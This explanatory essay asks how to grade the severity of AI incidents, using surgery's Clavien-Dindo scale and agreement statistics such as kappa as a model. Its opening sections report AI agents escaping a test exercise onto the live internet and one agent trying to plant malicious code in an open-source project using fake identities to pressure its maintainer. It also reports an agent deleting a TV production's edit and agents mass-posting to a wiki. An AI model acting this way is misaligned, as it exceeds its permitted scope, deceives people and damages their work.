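# Severity grading for AI incidents and model failures: what surgery's complication grades show

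## What a severity grade is for and how agreement between graders is measured

A severity grade is a level on an ordered scale for how bad an event was. Surgeons grade complications this way, and nuclear regulators grade accidents at power plants. Several public databases collect events in which AI caused harm, and new laws require companies to report some of them, but the databases and laws don't use a common scale. A grade is useful only if people who grade the same event independently, using the same facts, give it the same grade. Statisticians call this inter-rater reliability and have several ways to measure it.

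Careful people can disagree about how severe an event was even when it is well documented. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a hacking exercise for AI agents, which are models that work on their own over many steps. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents went outside the exercise in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It used fake identities it had created to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm, but AISI is treating the episode as a serious incident.

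One reader grades the damage and picks the lowest grade, because nobody was hurt and the project never accepted the code. Another grades what the agent attempted and what stopped it, which in several cases, AISI writes, was "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier", and picks a high grade. Both have the facts right, but they would also rank other events differently. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that reportedly wiped a finished season from a production server and destroyed months of work. The first reader would rank the lost season well above the failed attack, and the second might well do the reverse.

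It matters which grader is right. In American aviation, the grade determines whether an operator has to report an event. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that an event with a death, an injury or enough damage is an "accident" and operators must always report it, while reporting of lesser "incidents" is voluntary unless an authority demands it. A regulator with few investigators can also use grades to decide what to investigate first. If a database shows 20 serious incidents one year and 40 the next, either more serious incidents happened or the graders got stricter, and only measuring how the graders grade can show which. Comparisons between AI systems have the same problem, because a developer whose staff grade leniently will seem to have the safer product.

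### Incident, hazard, near miss and model failure

Graders have to agree on what sort of event they are grading before they can grade it. The most widely cited definitions come from the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. A serious incident involves a death or "serious" harm of the other kinds, but Perset and Aranda leave the assessment of seriousness for further discussion and add that each jurisdiction may define it differently.

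A near miss is an event that would have caused harm but for chance or a late intervention. Under the OECD's definitions it is a hazard. The editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection drawn mainly from press reports, count it as an incident because their working definition covers any "alleged harm or near harm event". *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The AIID has a separate category, the "issue", for harm that has not yet occurred or been detected, and its editors plan to align this category with the OECD's hazards. So even before anyone grades its severity, the attack on the open-source project is classified differently under the two definitions. If AISI is right that it did no harm, it is a hazard under the OECD's and an incident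 under the AIID's.

A model failure is unwanted behaviour by an AI model, in a test or in use, whether or not it hurt anyone. In 2026 agents from OpenAI wrote roughly 18,000 posts to a dormant German-language wiki. OpenAI treated this as misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what its makers intended, rather than as a security incident. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The wiki episode fits neither category cleanly, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out. A scale based only on harm would give all such failures the lowest grade or leave them out.

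Severity is also easy to confuse with three neighbouring things.

The first is likelihood. The OECD uses "risk" to mean the probability of an event combined with the severity of its consequences, so a risk score includes likelihood and a severity grade does not. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts or outside testing. That leaves the risk uncertain but does not change how bad the July episode was.

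Urgency also differs from severity. Once AISI had stopped the runs and isolated the machines, within about an hour of the alert, the episode was much less urgent but no less severe. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes three tracks in the reporting process that OpenAI announced in September 2026. The company will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those that involve third parties, will take longer. These tracks sort cases by how much investigation remains, so a grave case with clear facts could be published months before a trivial one whose facts are harder to establish.

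Blame, finally, depends on who could have acted differently. AISI concedes that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour. It had left internet access open and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no permitted solution. These facts matter for deciding who should change what, but the maintainer would have received the same malicious code whoever was at fault.

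Severity is easiest to separate from likelihood when the harm has already happened. A near miss has no harm to grade, so the grader has to consider the harm that could plausibly have followed, which partly depends on likelihood. The OECD's definition of a serious hazard, one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster, also depends on likelihood in this way. This is one reason to record actual and potential harm separately. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction in its framework for reporting systems, which treats the type of incident and the "level of risk materialization", or how far a risk has turned into harm, as separate dimensions.

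Surgery is a useful precedent because it once had a similar problem. Surgeons reported "minor" and "major" complications without a common understanding of either word, so nobody could safely compare one hospital's results with another's. Since 2004 they have had a widely used scale, the Clavien-Dindo classification, which grades a complication from I to V mainly by the treatment it required, and they have tested how closely its users agree. The parallel is limited because a surgical complication leaves a medical record, whereas the editors of the AIID often work from news stories that lack basic facts, such as how many people an event affected. Agreement on AI incidents is still worth measuring, because Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it.

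### Raw agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases that two graders graded the same. If they sort 100 incidents into "serious" and "not serious" and match on 90, raw agreement is 0.90.

That sounds good, but people also match by luck. Someone who stamps "not serious" on every file without opening it will agree with a careful colleague about every file the colleague finds minor. McHugh, writing in the journal *Biochemia Medica*, credits the statistician Jacob Cohen with raising this problem and with developing the standard remedy, a statistic called kappa, in the 1960s:

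kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa's denominator is the largest possible improvement over chance agreement, and its numerator is the improvement the graders achieved. Kappa is 1 when they agree on everything and 0 when they do no better than chance. Chance agreement is calculated from how often each grader uses each category, and is the rate at which their grades would match if they were unrelated.

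Suppose two pairs of graders each sort 100 incidents into minor and serious. In each pair, the graders agree on 90 incidents, and each grader gives the higher grade on five of the other 10. The only difference is that the first pair's incidents are mostly minor, while the second pair's are an even mix.

| | Mostly minor incidents | Even mix |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders choose "serious" | 5 | 45 |
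| Both choose "not serious" | 85 | 45 |
| Only the first chooses "serious" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second chooses "serious" | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the mostly minor pile, each grader calls 10 incidents serious and 90 not serious. By chance, they would both choose "serious" 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 of the time and both choose "not serious" 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 of the time, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. In the even mix, each grader uses each category half the time, so chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.80.

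The same number of disagreements counts for much more in the first pile because fewer incidents there were called serious by at least one grader. There are 15 of these, and the graders agree on 5. In the even mix there are 55, and they agree on 45. The 85 easy cases in the first pile raise raw agreement but are little evidence of whether the graders can recognise a serious incident.

Kappa can even turn negative. If the first pair agreed on 90 minor incidents and no serious ones, with the same five disagreements in each direction, raw agreement would still be 0.90, but chance agreement would be 0.905 and kappa would fall just below zero. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives a similar example, in which all the agreement falls in one category and kappa is also negative.

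Some statisticians, including Kilem Gwet, regard this as a defect in kappa. *Measuring agreement among several raters* summarises Gwet's objection that the overall shares of each category are the wrong basis for estimating how often graders agree by chance. Gwet's coefficient, AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and stays close to raw agreement when most incidents get the same grade. AC1 is 0.89 for the two graders who never agreed that an incident was serious.

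Raw agreement alone is hard to accept as a measure for severity grading, because serious incidents are usually rare and are the main reason for grading at all. Kappa is useful because it drops when graders cannot agree on those incidents. But, as critics point out, kappa is hard to interpret by itself. A kappa of 0.44 from a database full of trivial events and one of 0.80 from a file of grave ones may come from equally careful graders. Publishing the full table of ratings, or at least the raw agreement, alongside kappa helps readers interpret it. *Inter-rater reliability of three standardized functional tests*, a study of patients with low back pain, reports percentage agreement as well for this reason.

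### What counts as good agreement

Researchers usually describe kappa values in words, and most use the scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). On that scale, 0.01 to 0.20 is "slight" agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect".

These cut-offs are conventions rather than calculated boundaries, and *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, an orthopaedic study that uses the labels, calls them arbitrary but well recognised in its field. The back-pain study used a different set by the statistician Altman, which labels a kappa of 0.15 "poor" instead of "slight" and one of 0.70 "good" instead of "substantial". The labels also depend on the mix of cases, because kappa does. In the example above, both pairs of graders had ten disagreements, but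 one pair's agreement is labelled "moderate" and the other's "substantial". How much agreement is enough depends on the use. A kappa of 0.5 may be enough to spot a broad trend across thousands of incidents, where individual errors partly cancel out, but may be far too low to decide whether a particular company has broken a reporting law.

### Several grades and several graders

Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike. On a five-level scale, it counts a disagreement between II and III the same as one between I and V. Weighted kappa counts large gaps more heavily than small ones. *Beyond kappa* (1999) traces it to a 1968 paper by Cohen. The analyst chooses the weights. With linear weights, a gap of three levels counts three times as much as a gap of one, and with quadratic weights it counts nine times as much. This choice can change the result considerably, so a weighted kappa is hard to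 interpret without knowing the weights.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it too is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It allows any number of graders, can take the order of the grades into account, and still works when some grades are missing. That suits an incident database, where a dozen editors may each have graded a different part of the collection.

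The intraclass correlation measures agreement on numerical scores, such as ratings from 0 to 100. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases rather than from differences between graders or noise. Its several versions can give different results. If one grader always scores ten points above another, a version that measures consistency will be perfect, because the graders rank and space the cases identically, but a version that measures absolute agreement will be lower. For a law with a fixed threshold, only absolute agreement is suitable, because those ten points could determine whether a company has to report.

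### Reliability and validity

These statistics all measure reliability, which is whether graders agree, and not validity, which is whether the grade tracks what matters. A scale with poor reliability cannot have good validity, because when two graders give the same event different grades, at least one of them is wrong. But a scale can be reliable without being valid, since two graders who share a mistaken idea of what is serious can have a kappa of 1.

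The easiest way to raise reliability is to tie each grade to an anchor, an observable fact that determines the grade. McHugh contrasts recording whether a patient survived, on which data collectors rarely disagree, with recording how red the skin is around a wound, on which they often do. An AI scale based on the number of deaths would have an anchor as clear as survival, and graders would probably agree closely. But it would give the same lowest grade to a chatbot's spelling mistake, the attack on the open-source project, the 18,000 wiki posts and the lost television season.

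## How surgeons came to grade a complication by its treatment

Surgeons once had no agreed definitions of even their most familiar complications. *Classification of Surgical Complications* (Dindo, Demartines and Clavien, 2004) cites a review that found 56 definitions of anastomotic leak in 97 publications. An anastomosis is a surgical join, for example between two parts of the bowel, and a leak from it can be anything from a trace on a scan to the cause of a fatal infection. *Extended Clavien-Dindo classification of surgical complications* (Katayama, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2015) describes similar confusion in surgical trials, where some surgeons counted mishaps during the operation and others included problems that appeared long afterwards.

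Every hospital could count deaths the same way, but deaths had become too rare to be a useful measure for most operations. *Assessment of Complications After Pancreatic Surgery* (DeOliveira, Winter and colleagues, 2006) studied 633 patients who had a major pancreatic operation at Johns Hopkins Hospital. Twelve died, and another 358 survived at least one complication. A count of deaths would not have distinguished those 358 from the 263 patients who recovered without complications.

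### The 1992 scale and the 2004 revision

*Proposed classification of complications of surgery with examples of utility in cholecystectomy* (Clavien and Strasberg, 1992) was an early attempt at a common scale, which it applied to 650 planned gallbladder removals. Grade I covered small departures from the ideal recovery that needed only bedside care. Grade II covered complications that could have threatened the patient's life but left no lasting disability, with a subdivision for those that needed an invasive procedure. Grade III meant lasting disability or the loss of an organ, and grade IV meant death. Any complication that kept a patient in hospital for more than twice the median time for that operation was at least a grade II.

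This scale used several criteria. It split grade II into two parts by treatment, but defined grade III by lasting effects. A patient who needed a ventilator and then recovered fully therefore ranked below one whose voice stayed hoarse after thyroid surgery.

Few surgeons took up the 1992 scale, and Dindo and colleagues revised it in 2004. They dropped length of stay because it depends heavily on local policy and because surgeons don't know the median for every operation. Bolliger, Kroehnert and colleagues (2018), in *Experiences with the standardized classification of surgical complications (Clavien-Dindo)*, cite a study of nearly half a million heart bypass operations in 587 American hospitals, where length of stay varied in ways the researchers couldn't explain even after adjusting for patients' risk factors.

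The revision also created a separate grade, just below death, for life-threatening complications that need intensive or intermediate care. It replaced the grade for lasting disability with a suffix, "d", which a surgeon can add to any grade when the patient leaves hospital with the problem unresolved. The suffix means the patient needs follow-up before the full outcome is known. Hoarseness that needs no treatment is now grade Id, and the patient who recovered after ventilation is grade IVa.

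The revised scale has seven levels. In the table below, the examples in the third column come from the survey cases in *Perception of surgical complications among patients, nurses and physicians* (Slankamenac, Graf and colleagues, 2011). The last column shows how Katayama and colleagues grade a single complication, a leak from a join in the gut, as it moves up the scale.

| Grade | What the complication requires | Example | A leaking join |
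|---|---|---|---|
| I | Nothing beyond bedside care, physiotherapy and a short list of simple drugs | Nausea, treated with anti-sickness drugs | Small leak visible on imaging, no new treatment |
| II | Other drugs, blood transfusion or intravenous feeding | Irregular heartbeat, treated with beta-blockers | Antibiotics or artificial feeding |
| IIIa | A surgical, endoscopic or radiological procedure without general anaesthetic | Collapsed lung, drained under local anaesthetic | A new drain, guided by imaging |
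| IIIb | A procedure under general anaesthetic | Bleeding, stopped in a second operation | A second operation to repair or bypass the join |
| IVa | Intensive or intermediate care, with one organ failing | Kidney failure, treated with blood filtration | Failure of one organ, such as the lungs |
| IVb | Intensive or intermediate care, with several organs failing | Loss of blood supply to the bowel, with support for circulation and kidneys | Sepsis or failure of several organs |
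| V | (the patient dies) | Death | Death |

Surgeons may disagree about whether a trace on a scan is a leak, but they can still compare how many of their patients needed a second operation for a leak. The review that counted the 56 definitions had recommended grading leaks by the treatment they led to.

DeOliveira and colleagues note that each complication still needs a minimum criterion before anyone can grade it, and surgeons set these criteria differently. At Johns Hopkins, a leak from the pancreas counted if at least 50 ml of enzyme-rich fluid was still draining on or after the tenth day, or if an X-ray showed that the join had separated. The Japanese criteria from Katayama and colleagues count leaks from the third day. A small leak that dries up on day six is therefore a grade I complication under the Japanese criteria but isn't a complication under the Johns Hopkins ones. This makes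 counts of grade I complications the hardest to compare, and these complications are also poorly recorded.

Some grades also depend on things other than treatment. The number of failing organs separates IVa from IVb. The short list of drugs permitted in grade I reflects a judgement about which medicines indicate a trivial problem, and that judgement has changed. In 1992 a lower urinary infection stayed in grade I even if it needed drugs, but *Clinical examples of postoperative complications*, a later table for clinicians, puts a urinary infection that needs antibiotics in grade II. Strokes and brain haemorrhages belong in grade IV because many patients die of them and because Dindo and colleagues considered that all of them need intensive care. *Grading of Surgical Complications*, the version published by the British urologists' association (BAUS), excludes transient ischaemic attacks, or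 "mini-strokes", from grade IV.

### Complications, sequelae and failures to cure

Surgeons grade only complications, which Dindo and colleagues define as any deviation from the normal course after an operation. A deviation counts even if the patient notices nothing, as with some irregular heartbeats.

A sequela is an after-effect inherent in the procedure, such as being unable to walk after a leg amputation or developing diabetes after a surgeon removes the whole pancreas. A failure to cure is an operation that went smoothly but did not achieve its purpose. Residual tumour is the usual example, and *The Clavien–Dindo Classification of Surgical Complications* (Dindo, 2013) adds a hernia that soon returns.

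Neither gets a grade, however much the patient suffers. The amputee's nausea is a grade I complication, but the missing leg is not on the scale. This is an odd way to measure suffering, but a sensible way to compare how well operations went against what everyone expected, which is what surgeons wanted to do. The distinction can be hard to apply even to deaths. Bolliger and colleagues graded six months of patients on a Vienna surgical ward and put six deaths in grade V, although they say most of these patients died of advancing cancer rather than of surgery.

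The scale also covers only what happens after the operation. A surgeon who cuts a blood vessel by mistake and repairs it at once, with no later effect, has no complication to grade. Bolliger and colleagues describe other surgeons' proposal for a single scale that would cover events both during and after surgery and record such near misses in its lowest grade. The standard scale leaves them out, much as the OECD's definition of an AI incident does.

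### The case for treatment as the anchor

Dindo and colleagues chose treatment mainly because hospitals record it. Many studies of complications are retrospective, so researchers have to grade what other people wrote down. Doctors often describe a problem vaguely or not at all, but the drugs, drains and operations appear in both the physicians' and the nurses' notes. DeOliveira and colleagues found nearly everything they needed in an existing database and had to look up extra details, such as whether a patient received antibiotics, for only 37 of the 370 patients with complications. The method can also work with handwritten files. In *Measuring quality in colorectal cancer surgery in low- and middle-income countries*, Lindholm, Lindskogen and colleagues (2022) graded complications in 88 patients from a Sri Lankan hospital's paper records, though they left out grade I because they did not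 trust the records of minor problems.

Treatment is also hard to play down. Surgeons have an interest in calling their own complications minor, and a word like "minor" is easy to defend. But if the patient went back to the operating theatre for treatment under general anaesthetic, the complication is grade IIIb even if the surgeon calls it minor.

Another argument is that treatment adds to the harm. Anaesthesia, strong blood thinners and repeat operations put stress on patients and can cause new complications, so a problem that needs them is worse for that reason alone.

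All this makes treatment easy to record, but treatment measures severity only if doctors match it to the problem. Dindo and colleagues say they should, because medical resources are limited and doctors ought to choose the least invasive or least expensive treatment that works. When doctors don't follow this rule, the grade reflects their habits as well as the patient's condition.

### Why cost and the patient's view were left out

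The surgeons also considered grading complications from the payer's and the patient's points of view. They thought a single scale could not combine these with the medical view because the three correlate poorly.

They rejected cost as the basis for grades partly because hospitals had no uniform way to account for a complication's cost. A deeper problem was that death, the worst outcome for everybody, may cost little, so a scale based on cost could rank a patient who died on the first night below one who spent a month recovering from an infection. They suggested calculating costs separately.

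The surgeons called the patient's view crucial but too variable. How bad a complication feels depends on the patient's character, what the doctor explained and how ill the patient was beforehand. Someone whose health has improved dramatically after a liver transplant may put up with a complication that would dismay someone who came in for a hernia repair. Quality-of-life questionnaires could capture some of this, but one common survey measures eight dimensions of health, and a scale built that way would no longer be simple.

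They added the suffix "d" to mark a complication that the patient still has at discharge, but it is not always recorded. BAUS does not routinely include it in its datasets, and Bolliger and colleagues omitted it to make grading easier. Without it, a patient who goes home with a permanently damaged nerve can receive the same grade as one who goes home well.

### The check against length of stay

Dindo and colleagues asked 144 surgeons to grade sample cases and applied the scale to 6,336 patients who had planned operations at their Zurich hospital between 1988 and 1997. About 16% of the patients had at least one complication. If the grades were in the right order, patients with higher grades should have stayed in hospital longer. Dindo's team used each patient's worst complication for this comparison, whereas the later Comprehensive Complication Index (CCI) combines all of them.

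The table shows their results beside those from Johns Hopkins and Vienna. The Vienna figures are means, which a few very long stays can raise, and are based on only 58 complications.

| Worst complication | Zurich, median days | Johns Hopkins, median days | Vienna, mean days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 6 | 5.4 |
| I | 14 | 7 | 11.0 |
| II | 17 | 10 | 13.9 |
| IIIa | 20 | 15 | 16.6 |
| IIIb | 23 | 11 | 19.3 |
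| IVa | 26 | 17 | 45.8 |
| IVb | 53 | 39 | no cases |
| V | 18 | 17 | 16.7 |

In Zurich, hospital stays got longer with each grade up to IVb, and the correlation was very unlikely to be due to chance. This could be partly because bigger operations cause both worse complications and longer stays. But that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Johns Hopkins patients all had the same type of operation and their stays still generally rose with the grade. The exception was IIIb, where patients went home sooner than in IIIa, but only 19 patients had IIIb as their worst grade.

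This correlation is decent evidence that the grades are in a sensible order within one hospital, but weaker evidence that they measure severity, because treatment itself lengthens a hospital stay. A patient who has a second operation will usually stay longer to recover from it, even if a drain would have solved the problem. Some of the correlation would therefore appear even if doctors chose treatments badly.

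Grade is also a poor guide to how long any particular patient stays. In Zurich, some patients with a grade I complication stayed 44 days and some with a grade IVa stayed two. Bolliger and colleagues measured the correlation at 0.51, so grade accounted for about a quarter of the variation in stay. Grade V does not fit the pattern because death ends the stay, and Dindo and colleagues left it out of their correlation.

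The steps between grades are also unequal. Each step from I to IVa adds three days to the Zurich median, and the step from IVa to IVb adds 27. Averaging the grades as if they were ordinary numbers treats those steps as the same size.

Dindo and colleagues tested their scale against length of stay, although they had just removed that measure from the scale as unreliable. They argued that length of stay is misleading for comparisons between hospitals but informative within one, especially as theirs had no policy of early discharge at the time. By the same reasoning, the test cannot show that a grade IIIb complication in Zurich is as severe as a grade IIIb complication somewhere else.

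### When hospitals treat the same problem differently

Dindo and colleagues give the main counterexample themselves. After bowel surgery, a patient may develop an abscess in the abdomen. If the surgeon prescribes antibiotics, the complication is grade II. If a colleague drains the abscess through the skin, it is usually grade IIIa, and if the surgeon reopens the abdomen under general anaesthetic, it is grade IIIb. The choice may depend on the surgeon's opinion or on whether the hospital has a radiologist who can place the drain. Dindo and colleagues accepted this limitation and thought treatment was still the best basis for grading available. Some cases have remained hard to grade, and twenty years later Abbassi, Pfister and colleagues (2024) offered new guidance on them in *Milestones in Surgical Complication Reporting*.

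A hospital's treatment habits can affect its complication grades. In the Sri Lankan study, doctors gave antibiotics for every surgical wound infection, so all ten cases were grade II. The recommended treatment is to clean the wound first, without antibiotics, which would normally have made them grade I. Another 20 grade II complications were blood transfusions for anaemia, and most of those patients had been anaemic before surgery. Together these account for 30 of the 46 grade II complications. Lindholm and colleagues used the finding to identify where the hospital might be overtreating patients. But anyone using the grades to measure harm to patients would have thought the complications were worse than they were.

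Scarcity can instead lower a grade. A hospital without an intensive care bed may have to treat a critically ill patient on an ordinary ward, and a researcher who grades by the treatment given will then record a milder complication unless the patient dies. The definitions refer to complications "requiring" treatment, which could mean the treatment a patient needed or the treatment a patient got. Katayama and colleagues mostly write "indicated", which suggests they mean need. That wording would give the abscess the same grade in a hospital with a radiologist and in one without, but the grader then has to decide what the right treatment was, and loses much of the advantage of grading from a recorded fact. A scale that graded AI incidents by the developer's response would have the same problem, because a cautious company that withdrew a model over a small fault would seem to have had a worse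 incident than it did.

The largest test of the anchor across countries used data from the International Surgical Outcomes Study, which covered planned operations on 44,814 adults at 474 hospitals in 27 countries. *Prospective observational cohort study on grading the severity of postoperative complications* (Abbott, Patel and colleagues, 2019) compared the Clavien-Dindo grade of each of 11,664 complications with the investigators' own judgement, made with some guidance, of whether the complication was mild, moderate or severe.

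The two matched poorly. The intraclass correlation was 0.41 overall, 0.46 in the 19 high-income countries and 0.23 in the eight low- and middle-income countries. There were 3,143 complications in grades IV and V, but the investigators called only 1,916 complications of any grade severe, so they must have judged at least 1,227 of the grade IV and V complications (39%) to be mild or moderate. Some hospitals may send patients to intensive care as a precaution, which would produce this result, but the totals cannot confirm it.

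The study compared two scales rather than two graders, so a low figure does not show which scale was wrong. The investigators' judgement may also vary between countries. The gap between richer and poorer countries is what one would expect if treatment depends on resources, but the margins of error around the two figures overlap. Abbott and colleagues conclude that grading by treatment may introduce bias into international studies, and they advise caution. Their warning is more credible because they include Clavien and Demartines, two of the 2004 scale's three authors.

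### Whether patients, nurses and physicians rank severity alike

Slankamenac, Clavien and colleagues tested whether the grades match what people think is severe. They asked 227 patients, 143 nurses and 245 physicians to rate 30 complications, five for each grade from I to IVb, from 0 (not severe at all) to 100 (extremely severe). None of the raters saw the grades. The median rating rose with each grade, from 20 for grade I through 40, 50, 70 and 85 to 95 for grade IVb.

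Patients' ratings were on average 8.7 points lower than physicians', with nurses' ratings in between. The researchers concluded that the three groups see severity similarly, because they had decided beforehand that only a difference above 10 points would be clinically important. But they had also decided that a difference between 5 and 10 points, such as this one, was potentially important and would need further investigation.

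The bigger difficulty is that each description included the treatment. People who read that a patient needed a ventilator will probably rate the case as severe, and the same fact determines the grade. The most useful cases are those where one complication appears with several treatments:

| Complication | Median rating at each grade |
|---|---|
| Wound infection | 30 at I, 40 at IIIa, 40 at IIIb |
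| Bleeding ulcer | 50 at II, 50 at IIIa |
| Leaking join | 70 at IIIb, 90 at IVa, 95 at IVb |

Intensive care made a large difference to how people rated the leak. Treatment affected ratings much less at the lower grades. An infected wound moves from grade IIIa to IIIb if it is closed under general rather than local anaesthetic, but its median rating did not change. People also rated the wound below a bleeding ulcer that needed only drugs and a transfusion, even though the ulcer is grade II.

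In 2004, Dindo and colleagues had left out how patients feel about complications they have had. The survey also measured something different, because its respondents rated written descriptions, and about two-thirds of the patients had never had a complication after surgery. Bolliger and colleagues report that patients and physicians still differ substantially when they rate the patients' own complications. For that reason, the US National Cancer Institute has added patients' own reports to its system for grading the side effects of treatment.

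## How closely surgeons agree when they grade

Researchers have tested the reliability of surgical grades with written cases, hospital letters and full patient records. Kappa has ranged from 0.45 to 0.87. Much of that spread seems to come from which cases were chosen and how the scale was worded, rather than from how carefully people graded.

### Accuracy against the authors' own grades

Before publishing the current scale in 2004, Dindo and colleagues sent 14 written cases to 10 surgical centres in six countries, where 144 surgeons graded them. Of the 2,016 answers, 1,816 (90%) matched the grade that Dindo's team thought correct. The rate was 87% among Asian surgeons and 93% among Argentinian and Australian ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Junior doctors did about as well as experienced surgeons.

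This 90% is accuracy against an answer key, and it is not corrected for lucky guesses. It does not measure how often two surgeons agreed with each other. If two surgeons each grade 90% of cases correctly and their errors are independent, they will agree on at least 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9), and on more if the errors cluster in a few hard cases. With cases spread evenly over seven grades, chance agreement would be one in seven, so 81% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The survey therefore probably corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.8. Dindo's team did not report a kappa, though they did report the surgeons' opinions of the scale, which 91% called reproducible.

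The same questionnaire gave a much weaker result when researchers replaced the adult cases with ones from children's urology. The 51 respondents, 40 of whom finished, matched the key in 410 of 550 answers (75%). This time the researchers also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which was 0.63 for the grades alone, just under their minimum acceptable value of 0.667. When they included the suffix "d" for lasting disability, alpha fell to 0.49 because respondents hardly agreed on when to add it (alpha 0.27).

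Graders can also agree fairly well with one another but differ from the scale's developers. ClassIntra is a five-grade scale for events from first incision to skin closure, which the Clavien-Dindo scale leaves out. Grades depend on the treatment the event needed and the patient's symptoms. Bleeding that stops with routine care is grade I, and bleeding that threatens the patient's life is grade IV. For *Prospective validation of classification of intraoperative adverse events (ClassIntra)* (2020), Dell-Kuster, Gomes and colleagues sent 10 invented cases to surgeons and anaesthetists, and 136 replied. The intraclass correlation between them was 0.76, but on average they matched the developers' grades only 61% of the time. When they differed, they usually chose one grade lower.

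Part of the gap arises because an intraclass correlation gives some credit for near misses, while scoring against an answer key gives none. The rest may come from graders being lenient in the same way, which a measure of agreement cannot detect.

### Agreement between graders

Urologists have produced both the lowest kappa for the grades and one of the higher ones. In *Interobserver variability of Clavien-Dindo scoring in urology* (*International Journal of Urology*, 2014), researchers presented the scale to 81 urologists and 90 trainees at nine Polish centres and asked them to grade nine typical complications. On average, 69% agreed on a complication's grade (range 38% to 87%), and kappa was 0.45. In Montreal, 16 fully qualified urologists and 16 trainees graded 20 real complications from a year of quality meetings at their hospital. Agreement was 75% and kappa was 0.71.

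The two percentages are close but the kappas are far apart, probably because the percentages measure different things. The Polish 69% appears to be the share of respondents who chose the most common grade. The Montreal 75% is the share of pairs of graders who matched, which is a stricter measure. The share of Montreal graders who chose the most common grade would be 82%.

Even in Montreal, graders were divided on one case. After a suspected bladder perforation, a patient stayed on a ventilator in intensive care for observation. Sixteen of the 32 graders chose grade II, seven chose IVa, and the other nine chose I, IIIa or IIIb. The definition of grade IV mentions both intensive care and a failing organ, and this patient was in intensive care but did not clearly have a failing organ.

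In *Modified Clavien-Dindo Classification for Adverse Events in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery*, Hidalgo, Martin and colleagues (2025) adapted the scale for ear, nose and throat surgery. They divided 35 written cases among four groups totaling 43 specialists and converted each person's answers into a score on the Comprehensive Complication Index (CCI). Alpha averaged 0.74 but was 0.86 in one group and 0.58 in another. Each group had different people and cases, so the cases may explain some of this difference.

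For *Zero-Shot Classification of Postoperative Complications From Real-World Discharge Letters* (2026), Warmer, Arzideh and colleagues had two senior surgeons independently grade 65 discharge letters from liver surgery. The surgeons used only the letters and the definitions of the grades. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.75.

The highest figure, 0.87, comes from ClassIntra rather than the Clavien-Dindo scale. Two teams separately graded the events from 755 abdominal operations, using details a researcher had noted in real time. They differed most often over bleeding and over injuries related to adhesions, bands of scar tissue that join organs. A team can settle its doubts before grading, so two teams may agree more closely than two individuals would.

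Pancreatic surgeons use a more specialised set of definitions, which grades each typical complication of their operations A, B or C. *Interobserver Variability in the International Study Group for Pancreatic Surgery (ISGPS)-Defined Complications* (Hendriks, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 52 experienced raters, four at each of 13 hospitals in eight countries. They all graded the same six written cases, and each also graded 30 random patients from their own hospital. On the written cases, they agreed 55% of the time when B and C counted as separate grades.

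| Setting | Graders | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General surgery, 2004 | 144 surgeons | 14 written cases | 90% match with the authors' key |
| Children's urology | 51 respondents | Written cases | 75% match with the key; alpha 0.63, or 0.49 with the suffix "d" |
| Urology, Poland | 171 urologists and trainees | 9 typical complications | 69% agreement; kappa 0.45 |
| Urology, Montreal | 32 urologists and trainees | 20 real complications, summarised | 75% agreement; kappa 0.71 |
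| Ear, nose and throat surgery | 43 specialists in four groups | 35 written cases | Average alpha 0.74, on CCI scores |
| Liver surgery | 2 surgeons | 65 discharge letters | Kappa 0.75; 0.84 on two levels |
| Events during surgery (ClassIntra) | 136 surgeons and anaesthetists | 10 written cases | Intraclass correlation 0.76; 61% match with the key |
| Events during surgery (ClassIntra) | 2 teams | Events from 755 operations | Kappa 0.87 |
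| Pancreatic surgery (grades A to C) | 52 raters | 6 written cases | 55% agreement; 68% on two levels |
| Pancreatic surgery (grades A to C) | 4 raters at each of 13 hospitals | 390 patients | 84% agreement on two levels |

### Why the figures differ

The two highest kappas in the table come from discharge letters and recorded operations. Written cases should be easier to grade than these real records, because whoever wrote them has already picked out the relevant facts, so the difficulty of the cases seems to matter more than their format.

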